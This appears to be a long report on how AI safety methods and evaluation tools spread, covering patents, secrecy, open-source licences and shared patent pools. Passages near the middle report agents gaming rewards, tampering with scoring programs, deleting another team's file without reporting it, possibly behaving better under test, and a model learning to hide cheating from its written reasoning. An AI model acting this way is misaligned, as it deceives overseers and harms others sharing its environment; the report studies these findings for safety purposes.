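### Why developers publish or keep methods secret

A patent owner can check a competitor's saw for infringement by buying one and taking it apart, but cannot inspect how a competitor trained its model, because the training happens on private computers. The model's behaviour may not reveal the method either, since different methods can produce similar behaviour. PatentVest concludes that OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret.

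Suppose an AI company could collect $10 million from a competitor that infringed a valid patent, and a court would uphold the patent half the time. If the patent covers a visible feature and the company has a 90% chance of noticing an infringement, the patent is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × $10 million = $4.5 million on average, before legal costs. If it covers a training method and the chance of noticing is 5%, the patent is worth $250,000. To get the patent, the company must also disclose the method publicly, which lets competitors learn it and use it without being caught.

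A guardrail falls in between, because anyone can see that a chatbot has refused to answer, but not whether it scored the draft in segments, as Alder's claim requires. The chance of detection also depends on what developers disclose, since a laboratory that describes its safety training in detail gives patent owners evidence they could not otherwise get. If owners began to sue over training methods, laboratories would have a reason to disclose less about how they make their models safe.

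Software patents are also vulnerable because US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas. An examiner first asks whether the claim covers an abstract idea, which includes any step a person could do mentally. If it does, the examiner asks whether the rest of the claim applies the idea in a practical way or adds something inventive. Telling a computer to carry out the idea is not enough.

Nvidia argued that nobody can update a neural network in their head. The examiner replied that the update could change a single weight, one of the values that determine a network's output, and that a "human can update a weigh value with no need for a machine". The examiner compared other steps in training the language model to a teacher giving a class a quiz. The main objection, however, was that the claims named a result without explaining how to achieve it. Nvidia could answer that objection by adding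 detail to the claims, but this would also make the patent easier to avoid.

The examiner had granted 74% of the applications they had decided, so they were not unusually strict. Some safety methods do pass this test. The examiner of IBM's application raised only obviousness in the 2026 rejection, and OpenAI obtained its patent on personal data.

Slow examination is a weaker reason not to patent. IPKat puts the usual wait at three to five years, and Nvidia's application has been pending for about four. The models the company had in mind in 2022 are now obsolete. But companies can often get patents faster. OpenAI obtained some of its early patents within nine or ten months by filing directly in the United States and requesting fast examination, and Gillham calculated an average of 11 months for its first patents, compared with 24 months for the industry. The moderation example also suggests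 that some safety techniques stay useful for years.

A developer that decides for these reasons not to patent a training method must still choose whether to publish it or keep it secret. Publishing can bring researchers recognition and encourage other developers to adopt their work, while secrecy keeps an advantage over competitors. Developers often do some of both, as BASF did when it patented its ammonia process and kept the catalysts secret. A laboratory can publish the idea behind its safety training while withholding the data.

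### What publication does not prevent

OpenAI published its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and engineers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. PatentVest says that nobody, including OpenAI, can now patent that technique. This is true of what OpenAI disclosed, since the US grace period for filing after publication ended long ago. But using some versions of a published method could still infringe a patent.

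Publishing a method gives no protection against someone who applied for a patent on it earlier. Suppose a company called Birch applied for a patent on Alder's three steps on 1 December 2025, and Alder published its paper on 1 March 2026. The paper would be too late to count as prior art against Birch. The patent office would publish Birch's application around June 2027, so for 15 months developers could adopt the method from Alder's paper without being able to find the application. If the office later granted the patent, Birch could sue both those developers and Alder.

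For example, the examiner relied on three applications by other inventors against IBM's red-teaming application. The patent office published them in 2024 and 2025, after IBM had filed, so IBM could not have found them in a patent search in October 2023. They still counted as prior art because their inventors had filed first. An unpublished application like these can also block a product if it later becomes a patent.

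Other companies can also patent improvements to a published method. If Alder's paper describes three steps, anyone may use those three without infringing a patent on a later, four-step version. But if attackers learn to spread harmful content across several answers, Birch could patent a fourth step that tracks the score over a whole conversation. Alder's original filter would remain free to use but might no longer work well enough to be useful. Alder could reduce this risk by describing likely extensions in its paper, since an obvious improvement doesn't qualify for a patent.

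A paper blocks a later patent only if someone finds it and recognizes its relevance. The examiner who rejected Nvidia's claims relied on two earlier patent applications, one about redacting confidential terms from documents and the other about reusing a classifier's output as training data. If an examiner overlooks a relevant machine learning paper and grants the patent, a developer can still use the paper to challenge the patent, but has to pay to do so. A large company can afford that more easily than a small safety laboratory.

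Finally, an owner that holds patents only for defense may later change its plans or sell them. Anthropic's purchases show that safety patents can be sold, and the next buyer may use them differently. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively, and PatentVest's reading of the portfolio is consistent with that pledge. But PatentVest also notes that OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and that shareholders might want it to earn money from its patents. A developer that fails might sell its patents to a firm that makes its money from lawsuits. The threat of a countersuit would not deter such a firm, because it sells no products that could infringe anyone else's patents.

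## How do alignment and evaluation tools spread, and what holds them back?

Laboratories publish many of their alignment methods, so other developers can usually adopt them without a patent licence. Adoption can still take years. The histories of two widely used training techniques give a rough idea of the delay and its causes.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula that scores how helpful or harmless an answer is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people supply the reward instead, by comparing two short clips of the system's behaviour and choosing the better one.

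A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, gives the formula. If the reward model assigns total rewards of *a* and *b* to clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, it predicts that the person will pick A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising choice changes the model more. The original system then trains on the predicted rewards, so people no longer have to judge everything it does.

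The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a complex new behaviour.

Other researchers built on the paper quickly. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes a 2018 extension that started the training with human demonstrations. But the technique took much longer to reach other companies' products. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019 and made models trained this way the default for its paying developers in January 2022. Anthropic described its own assistant, trained on human preferences, in April 2022, four years and ten months after the first paper.

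Two of the paper's authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so the company had more than the paper to work from. Meta is a better example of adoption by a developer with no part in the original work. In July 2023, just over six years after the paper, it released Llama 2, whose chat version it had trained on human preferences.

Patents don't explain this delay, and much of it came from a lack of demand for the method rather than a failure to spread. In 2017 no language model was good enough for a company to sell as a general assistant, so developers had little reason to train one on people's preferences. Meta followed about 18 months after OpenAI's commercial use of the method in January 2022.

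### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (2022) reduced the need for human judgments. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. The model drafted an answer, criticised the draft against a principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, an AI system compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human ones in training the reward model.

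The method needed no human labels for harmfulness, although people still judged helpfulness. One aim was to save time by letting developers change a principle without collecting new human labels. Another was to stop the model from giving evasive answers, a common side effect of earlier training against harm.

Google used part of Constitutional AI within about a year. Its first Gemini report, from December 2023, described a recipe "loosely inspired" by the method. Google used versions of its own content policies as the constitution, had a language model revise answers and choose between them, and then trained Gemini on the results. A year later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using the approach for its V3 model, with the model's own votes as feedback. DeepSeek used it to improve answers to open-ended questions in general, so its adoption is little evidence about safety.

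| Technique | First paper | Later developer | First public account of use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | June 2017 | Anthropic | April 2022 | 4 years 10 months |
| Human feedback | June 2017 | Meta | July 2023 | 6 years 1 month |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Google | December 2023 | 1 year |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 2 years |

These lags are upper limits for the developers listed, since a company may use a technique long before it writes about it. Other companies may have adopted the techniques without saying so. Constitutional AI was also easier to adopt because by December 2022 several laboratories already had capable language models and the software for training them on preferences, so they could add the technique to an existing process.

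OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, trains a model on written rules, as Anthropic had already done. The resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic. The spread of software is easier to trace, because developers who use a shared tool often name it.

### Six shared tools

*Inspect* is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing language models. According to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*, an Inspect test has three main components: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. In a test of Alder's chatbot, for example, the dataset might contain 500 dangerous requests. The solver would put each request to the chatbot, and the scorer would decide whether the chatbot had refused. Another laboratory could keep the dataset and scorer and connect its own model.

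Anthropic's Petri tests models in situations for which nobody has written a fixed set of questions. Anthropic explains that an automated agent holds long conversations with the model under test, playing users and simulating software tools. Petri then scores and summarises the model's behaviour. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 starting scenarios on each of 14 models, or 1,554 combinations. A person who needed half an hour for each would take 777 hours.

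Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak are red-teaming tools. PyRIT helps a tester generate attacks, send them to a system and score the replies. Garak is closer to a vulnerability scanner, with a library of ready-made attacks that it runs one after another.

The other two tools are safety classifiers, which do the same kind of job as Alder's Breakwater. Meta's Llama Guard labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and identifies the type of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy the developer has written and reasons about whether a message breaks it, so the developer can change the rules without retraining the classifier.

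| Tool | Public release | Licence | Current steward | Evidence of outside use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | May 2024 | MIT | UK AI Security Institute | Contributions from other safety institutes and leading AI developers |
| Petri | October 2025 | MIT | Meridian Labs | Used in a collaboration with OpenAI |
| PyRIT | February 2024 | MIT | Microsoft | Mostly downloads and GitHub stars |
| garak | 2023 | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA | Red Hat connected it to its own testing software; otherwise mostly downloads and stars |
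| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Meta's community licence | Meta | MLCommons, an industry group, used it to grade answers in a 2024 safety benchmark |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI | Discord and others tested it before release |

Downloads and stars are weak evidence of adoption. A star on GitHub, the site where most of these projects keep their code, takes one click. Download counts can overstate or understate use. A company's test server that reinstalls PyRIT 20 times a day produces 7,300 downloads a year, while a company that keeps an internal copy for a thousand engineers may produce only one.

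Code contributions are stronger evidence of adoption, because contributors have to understand a tool well enough to improve it. UK AISI counted over 50 contributors to Inspect in the tool's first months, including some at other safety institutes and leading AI developers. Petri also runs on Inspect. But an engineer's contribution doesn't show that their company relies on Inspect when deciding whether to release a model.

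Anthropic, which created Petri, is its best-documented user. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* also mentions Petri's use in a collaboration with OpenAI. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit. Competitors may be more willing to depend on a tool that Anthropic doesn't control, though it is too early to tell.

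### Public methods, unequal results

Even if every developer uses the same published methods, their models may not be equally safe. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results on "reward hacking", which means satisfying a scoring system without properly doing the task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

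In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Other agents tampered with the scoring program. The uncertainty ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%), but far too narrow to explain a difference of 62 percentage points.

Gray Swan measured how the models behaved, and the results don't identify which techniques went into training them, so the scores shouldn't be read as a ranking of who has adopted the most safety methods. Models from a single company also differ a great deal. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times the rate of Claude Opus 5.5. Each company had access to its own methods throughout, so something other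 than the spread of methods between companies must explain those gaps.

Some models may have been trained on tasks with more loopholes and learned to exploit them. Some may also recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem in Petri by making its scenarios more realistic. To measure adoption, researchers would need to know which methods each developer used, and preferably compare the same model with and without them, but developers seldom publish enough information to do this.

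### Unpublished data and know-how

AI companies publish a lot of safety research. Google (2025) counted more than 300 of its own papers on responsibility and safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five large AI companies with six US universities and found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once a model is in use, such as bias.

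So publication is strongest for the kinds of method discussed here, but a count of papers doesn't show whether an outsider could reproduce the work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, measures disclosure more directly by scoring AI developers out of 100 for what they reveal about their models and business. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models.

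Part of that fall may come from the new questions and companies added to the index in 2025. The low marks for training data still matter for diffusion. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among the training material, which a competitor could have guessed. To copy the method, the competitor would also need to know what instructions the judges received and how Google handled their disagreements. Missing details of this kind delayed American firms that had licences to German chemical patents.

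How much a company discloses can also change from one model to the next. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. Google published one later that month, and an AI governance expert called it "meager". Fortune added that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and that OpenAI would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

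### How Google shared a training mistake

Developers often keep practical details to themselves, but in October 2026 Google disclosed a mistake it had made in training a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well.

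Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

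Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start and the number of cheats rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning would then have risen from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many. Anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for mentions of cheating would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the silence. But the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

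Another developer can use this lesson immediately, with almost no work, by checking whether its own penalties reach the model's reasoning. The check doesn't require Google's code or data, but the developer first has to find the passage, which comes more than 90 pages into the report. Cheng's post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, made the passage easier to find.

### Staff, cost and usefulness

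The early history of human feedback suggests that developers need experienced staff to make a published method work. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" at DeepMind and later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that hires someone like him gains years of experience with unpublished failed attempts. Smaller developers may not be able to afford such hires.

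Shared tools can partly make up for a lack of experience. UK AISI spent two years building its system for testing advanced models, then published a playbook on how it works to make such testing easier for others. But someone still has to interpret the results. A model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, so an inexperienced team might run Inspect correctly and still trust a false score. For this reason, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encouraged evaluators to examine transcripts for cheating and to share what they find.

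The amount of human labor needed depends heavily on the method. In 2017, an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a new trick, but Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2. At one minute each, a million comparisons would take about 16,700 hours. Constitutional AI avoids much of this labor, which may have helped it spread, but it still requires a model good enough to judge answers and the computing power to train on those judgments.

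Safety methods can also make a product less useful. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its developer installs a free classifier that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The classifier will block 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones. About 92% of the blocked messages will therefore be harmless, and some of the customers who sent them may leave.

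A developer using the Llama Guard classifier could raise its threshold, so that it blocks fewer messages, both harmful and harmless, or send doubtful cases to a larger and more expensive model. Either choice requires testing on the developer's own traffic, so two companies that both report using Llama Guard may get very different amounts of protection from it.

Cost and loss of usefulness are convincing explanations for partial adoption because they apply even when the code is free. How much each matters is uncertain because developers rarely announce that they tried a safety method and rejected it, so the public record mostly contains successes.

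### Limited access to models

Outside researchers need more access to a model for some tests than for others. Petri can query any model through the same paid service that ordinary developers use. Its most realistic tests use an add-on called Dish and run with the model's real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it) and the software that surrounds the model in actual use. Outside researchers can often download Petri but not that prompt or software.

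Limited access to models hinders independent testers more than developers, who have full access to their own models. It could still slow the spread of techniques, because researchers who can't test a method on the strongest models can't show the developers of those models that it works. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to data on how deployed models behave.

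### Competition law

Competition law forbids some agreements between rival companies, and developers may worry that cooperating on safety will look like one. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) suggested ways for AI developers to cooperate at less legal risk. The risk is greatest when competitors agree to delay or withhold a product. A company that publishes a classifier for anyone to download makes no agreement with its rivals.

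Competition law therefore seems a poor explanation for slow adoption of the six tools above. Anthropic and OpenAI have also worked together on testing, even though they compete directly. The law might matter more if developers tried to agree not to release any model that failed a particular test. But a joint refusal to adopt a safety method can also bring legal trouble. SawStop, for example, accused the saw makers of conspiring not to adopt its brake.

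### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some safety research would help attackers if it were published in full. A list of prompts that get chatbots to give instructions for a chemical weapon is as useful to someone who wants to build the weapon as to a developer who wants to block the prompts. The developer can share the list privately, but may not trust a small company or an unknown researcher enough to include them.

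Test questions that become public can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well on the test without being any safer. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason. It publishes the scores and its methods for free, and Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to developers. Another laboratory can copy the general approach, but it can't run the same test on a new model without Gray Swan's help.

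## What do patent pledges, shared licences and open-source terms change?

A developer who downloads a published safety tool may need permission from anyone who holds a patent on the method it uses. A patent owner can give that permission in advance, either to everyone or only to members of a group. Its value depends on whether the owner can revoke it and what the user must avoid doing to keep it.

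### OpenAI's pledge

A patent pledge is a public promise by a patent owner to limit how it enforces its patents. OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) is two short paragraphs long, and only the last sentence contains a specific commitment. OpenAI pledges to "only use our patents defensively", as long as the other party does not threaten or assert a claim against OpenAI, start a proceeding against it, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

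Nobody has to pay or register to benefit from OpenAI's patent pledge. But OpenAI does not define "defensively", and the exceptions are broad. The word "claim" could mean any legal claim, so a newspaper that sued OpenAI over copyright might lose the pledge's protection. It is also unclear whether a developer would lose protection by suing another company, because the words "against us" appear only at the end of the third exception.

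The exception for harm is the widest. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), a critique by a law firm, argues that harm could include competing with OpenAI or even criticising it. That reading would be a problem for people who test AI systems. Suppose Alder writes its own program for removing personal data that follows the steps in OpenAI's patent on the subject. Alder then publishes a test in which ChatGPT reveals personal data, and a bank cancels its contract with OpenAI. Alder has harmed OpenAI in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the test helped OpenAI's users. A court might read the exception more narrowly, since a promise that excluded every competitor and critic would be nearly worthless, but Alder can't be sure it would.

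MBHB also doubts that anyone could rely on the pledge in court. It argues that a statement on a website is not a contract, that OpenAI can change or withdraw the pledge at any time, and that it probably would not bind a company that bought OpenAI's patents.

MBHB may go too far in concluding that the pledge gives no defence. Under a rule called equitable estoppel, a US court can stop a patent owner from enforcing a patent against someone the owner led to believe it would not sue. This doesn't require a contract, but the defendant must have relied on that belief and must stand to suffer if the owner is allowed to enforce the patent. Alder would therefore want a record showing that it read the pledge before it built the product. Even then, it would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether the defence worked.

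A British court has ruled on a similar promise by the vaccine maker Moderna. In October 2020 Moderna said it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against other makers of pandemic vaccines "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022 it narrowed the promise to poorer countries, and later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, which argued that the original pledge still protected them. In 2024 the UK High Court ruled that the pledge did not protect them after the March 2022 change. It was the first court to analyse how to interpret a patent pledge and whether others could enforce it.

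OpenAI's pledge would be harder to interpret than Moderna's. Moderna's promise covered one kind of product and was tied to the end of the pandemic, though people could disagree about when that was. OpenAI gives no end date, and its protection depends on how each user behaves. A judge would have to decide what counts as harm, and whether OpenAI could withdraw the promise from a developer who had already built a product around it. The British decision would not bind a US court.

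OpenAI also gave up little when it made the pledge. MBHB found that it had only 11 granted US patents in October 2024, although the portfolio has grown since. The larger risk is that someone else will eventually own the patents. Patent owners can guard against this with a more formal commitment. Members of the License on Transfer network, which Google started in 2014, commit not to transfer their patents to firms that make money from patent lawsuits. By late 2017 the network had 180 members with more than 180,000 patents.

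### The Shared AI License Foundation

Under a shared patent licence, members of a group license a defined set of their patents to one another. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, launched on 8 April 2026 to do this for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech sit on its board. eBay and TD Bank Group attend as observers, and the payments company Block and the design software company Figma have also joined.

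Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes the members' licence as worldwide, royalty-free and non-exclusive. Members cannot transfer it or pass it on. If Alder joined and published a training method that IBM had patented, Alder could use the method, but a university that wrote its own version would have to join SAIL or ask IBM for permission.

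Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reports that the licence covers foundation models and the software that enables them, including training software. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and field-specific uses of a model. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk call this scope deliberately narrow.

A method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests should fall within the licence, because it changes the foundation model itself. A guardrail such as Breakwater is harder to classify. It could count as enabling software because it runs alongside the model, or as part of an application because it screens what one product shows its users. If Alder adapted it for a hospital's chatbot, the exclusion for specific fields would probably apply.

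Whether SAIL's licence covers stand-alone evaluation tools is similarly unclear. The case for coverage is stronger when a developer uses Inspect while training a model than when an auditor uses it to test a finished product without building any model. The answer depends on how Section 6.5 of SAIL's membership agreement defines the covered technologies. SAIL's launch announcement mentions neither guardrails nor evaluation tools, so a safety laboratory should get a written answer from SAIL before relying on the licence for either.

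SAIL also announced that its members had filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families since 2019. Scherer describes these as patents on foundational AI, but the members probably share far fewer. The same article includes estimates from the data company LexisNexis of how many of the members' patents would qualify.

| Member | Share of its own patents that qualify | Share of all qualifying patents |
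|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4.3% | 60.2% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 31.7% |
| Meta | 1.7% | At most 7.8% |
| Anthropic | 41.2% | 0.3% |

The figure for Meta in the last column is what remains after subtracting the other three companies' figures. The Anthropic row allows a rough estimate of the total. GreyB counts 30 granted patents for Anthropic, and 41.2% of 30 is about 12. If those 12 are 0.3% of the total, the members share about 4,000 patents. GreyB and LexisNexis may count patents differently, and the 0.3% is rounded, so the true number could easily be a thousand higher or lower.

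IBM and Microsoft therefore contribute most of the patents, while Anthropic contributes a large part of its small portfolio and gets access to theirs. If the patent office grants IBM's application on red-teaming and the method counts as covered technology, Anthropic and the other members could use the method for free.

But OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not joined by mid-April, so the licence didn't cover Nvidia's application on training a model to avoid restricted text, or OpenAI's filings on moderation and deliberative alignment. SAIL was still looking for members on 29 May, according to *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026). In April, Linda Biel, managing director of Jamster Capital, which runs SAIL's daily operations, said SAIL had not ruled out Chinese companies but was wary of any with a history of ignoring intellectual property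 rights.

### The Linux model

Biel told Scherer that SAIL is modelled on the Open Invention Network, which began in 2005 to protect the open-source operating system Linux from patent lawsuits. In January 2026 the network had more than 4,000 members, which together held over three million patents (Open Invention Network, 2026).

Under Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, each member lets the others use its patents royalty-free in a defined list of open-source software called the Linux System. In return, it gets the same permission from them, plus a licence to use the network's own patents in any product. A member that sues another over the Linux System generally loses its licence to the network's patents.

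Members can depend on this agreement more than developers can depend on OpenAI's pledge. Any member can enforce it directly against any other. A member that sells a patent must sell it subject to the agreement, so the buyer has to respect the licence. A member can limit its commitment on 30 days' notice, but existing members keep the licences they already have. The limit mainly excludes later members and later additions to the software list.

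Unlike SAIL, the network also defines its scope by listing the software it covers, more than 5,100 packages by August 2026. A developer can look up whether a particular program is on the list, whereas a SAIL member has to decide whether a guardrail counts as enabling software. The disadvantage is that someone has to keep adding new programs. Managing IP's *‘Wait and see’: Open Invention Network steers clear of AI* reports that the network left AI technologies out of one update. The latest update, in January 2026, added over 650 packages in areas including security and data centres.

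Defining a licence's coverage by a list of software works well for shared safety tools. If the network added Inspect to its list, a small laboratory could use it without fear of a patent lawsuit from any member whose licence covered the addition. The laboratory would have to join, but membership is free for organisations with revenue below $10 million. Open Invention Network's *Participation Fees* lists annual charges of $1,000 to $24,000 for larger organisations. Amanda Brock, who heads the open-source organisation OpenUK, has questioned why SAIL's founders didn't extend the existing network, and considers SAIL's price a deterrent.

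For a large company, either fee is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. The Open Invention Network puts the average cost of defending a patent case at $4 million, though it has an interest in a high figure because it sells protection. On that estimate, SAIL's $25,000 fee would pay for itself if membership reduced the chance of a lawsuit by about 0.6 percentage points a year. But membership only protects against lawsuits from other members, and a firm that buys patents in order to sue has no reason to join.

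Google and Amazon support the Linux network but had not joined SAIL when Scherer wrote in April. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Scherer that several leading AI companies want to protect products they consider distinctive. By contrast, many companies depend on Linux without selling it as their main product. If this explanation is right, companies should be more willing to share patents on evaluation tools than on the training methods that improve their own chatbots.

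### Patent terms in open-source licences

Developers can also get patent permission through a software's licence, without joining anything. Inspect, Petri and PyRIT use the MIT licence, while garak and gpt-oss-safeguard use Apache 2.0. Both are permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse of the code, but they treat patents differently.

Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes code also gives every user a free patent licence. The licence covers only the contributor's patent claims that the contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or in combination with the software as it stood when the code was submitted. If a user files a lawsuit or counterclaim against anyone, alleging that the software infringes a patent, all the user's patent licences for that software end on the day of filing. The user keeps the copyright licence to the code.

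The MIT licence permits anyone to use, copy, modify and sell the software but doesn't mention patents. A user could argue that permission to "use" and "sell" the code would mean little if the person who gave it could then sue for patent infringement. Courts sometimes accept this argument and find an implied patent licence. But the outcome depends on the facts, and the user has to argue the point after the owner has sued or threatened to.

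Suppose a company called Cedar contributes a scoring module to an evaluation tool that many developers share. Cedar has a patent on the scoring method. Another contributor, Birch, has a patent on how its own module generates test prompts. Alder uses the tool. Two years later, Cedar decides that Alder has become a serious competitor and sues it.

| What Cedar sues Alder over | If the tool uses Apache 2.0 | If the tool uses MIT |
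|---|---|---|
| The scoring method in Cedar's own module | Alder has a licence, and Cedar loses its licence from Birch | Alder must argue that it has an implied licence |
| A method that Cedar patented and another contributor added to the tool later | Alder has no licence from Cedar, but Cedar still loses its licence from Birch | Alder's argument for an implied licence is much weaker |
| A separate program that Alder wrote using Cedar's scoring method | Alder has no licence, and Cedar loses nothing | Alder has no licence, and Cedar loses nothing |

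In the first row, Apache 2.0 fully protects Alder from this patent. In the second, Cedar's contribution never used the later method, so Cedar never licensed its patent on that method. Suing is still risky for Cedar, because Birch could then sue Cedar if it kept using Birch's module. The size of that risk depends on whether Cedar still needs the tool. A firm that had bought Cedar's patents and made no software of its own could ignore the threat. Even then, Alder would normally keep the licence it already had on the scoring method.

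The last row matters most for the spread of a technique, rather than of one piece of software. A laboratory that reads the documentation and writes its own version gets no patent licence under either set of terms. The owner would have to pledge the patent separately to protect that laboratory.

In practice, tools under the MIT licence probably carry little risk of patent suits from the companies that released them. Microsoft, for example, would have difficulty justifying a suit against people for using PyRIT after giving it away. Outside contributors are a less predictable risk, and choosing Apache 2.0 at the start would reduce it with almost no extra work. Changing the licence later is harder, because the project may need to ask past contributors to agree to the new patent terms.

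Neither licence protects a tool from patent claims by someone who never contributed to it. For instance, if Nvidia obtained a broad patent on training against restricted text, its contributions to garak would not give anyone a licence to train models that way.

### Have shared patents spread technology?

IBM proposed the Eco-Patent Commons in 2006 to share patents on environmental technology, and launched it in January 2008 with Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony. Many large companies held such patents without using them, and IBM thought the owners would lose little by opening them to everyone. In the end, 13 companies pledged 248 patents on 94 inventions. They promised irrevocably not to enforce these patents against environmentally beneficial uses, though they could still enforce them against some companies that asserted patents against a pledging company. Users didn't have to join the commons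 or pay.

In *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology*, Hall and Helmers compared 238 of the pledged patents with others in the same technologies or from the same companies. The pledged patents did cover environmental inventions. They were about as valuable as the companies' other patents but less valuable than others in the same fields, judging by measures such as citations and the number of countries where the owners had filed. Most of the pledges dated from late 2008 and the citation data stopped in early 2012, so it was too soon to tell whether the commons had increased the use of the inventions.

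Citations through 2016 provide clearer evidence. Before the pledge, later inventors cited the pledged patents less often than comparison patents from the same patent offices, years and technical fields, and the pledge did not change this. In a survey of inventors who had cited pledged patents, no respondent knew that the patents were in the commons.

The owners seem to have lost interest too. By July 2017, 82% of the main patents on the pledged inventions were no longer in force, including 38% for which the owners had stopped paying renewal fees. The commons had closed in 2016. In interviews, company representatives complained that they could not find out who was using the inventions. The owners had also given potential users little information beyond the patents, which would have been a problem especially for those in developing countries.

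This is strong evidence that the Eco-Patent Commons failed, but weaker evidence about free access in general. Companies chose which patents to pledge and had an incentive to keep the valuable ones. Bell had no such choice under the 1956 decree, and citations to its patents rose by 17%. An AI company that pledged only patents it had no use for might get good publicity without helping other developers much. SawStop's late offer to give up one of its many patents raised the same doubt about how much it would help others.

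The Medicines Patent Pool has had more success. It negotiates licences from drug companies and offers them to generic manufacturers, which can then sell the drugs in an agreed set of developing countries. *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2024) found that licensing rose immediately and sharply when a patent entered the pool. Market entry by manufacturers and sales also rose, but both by much less.

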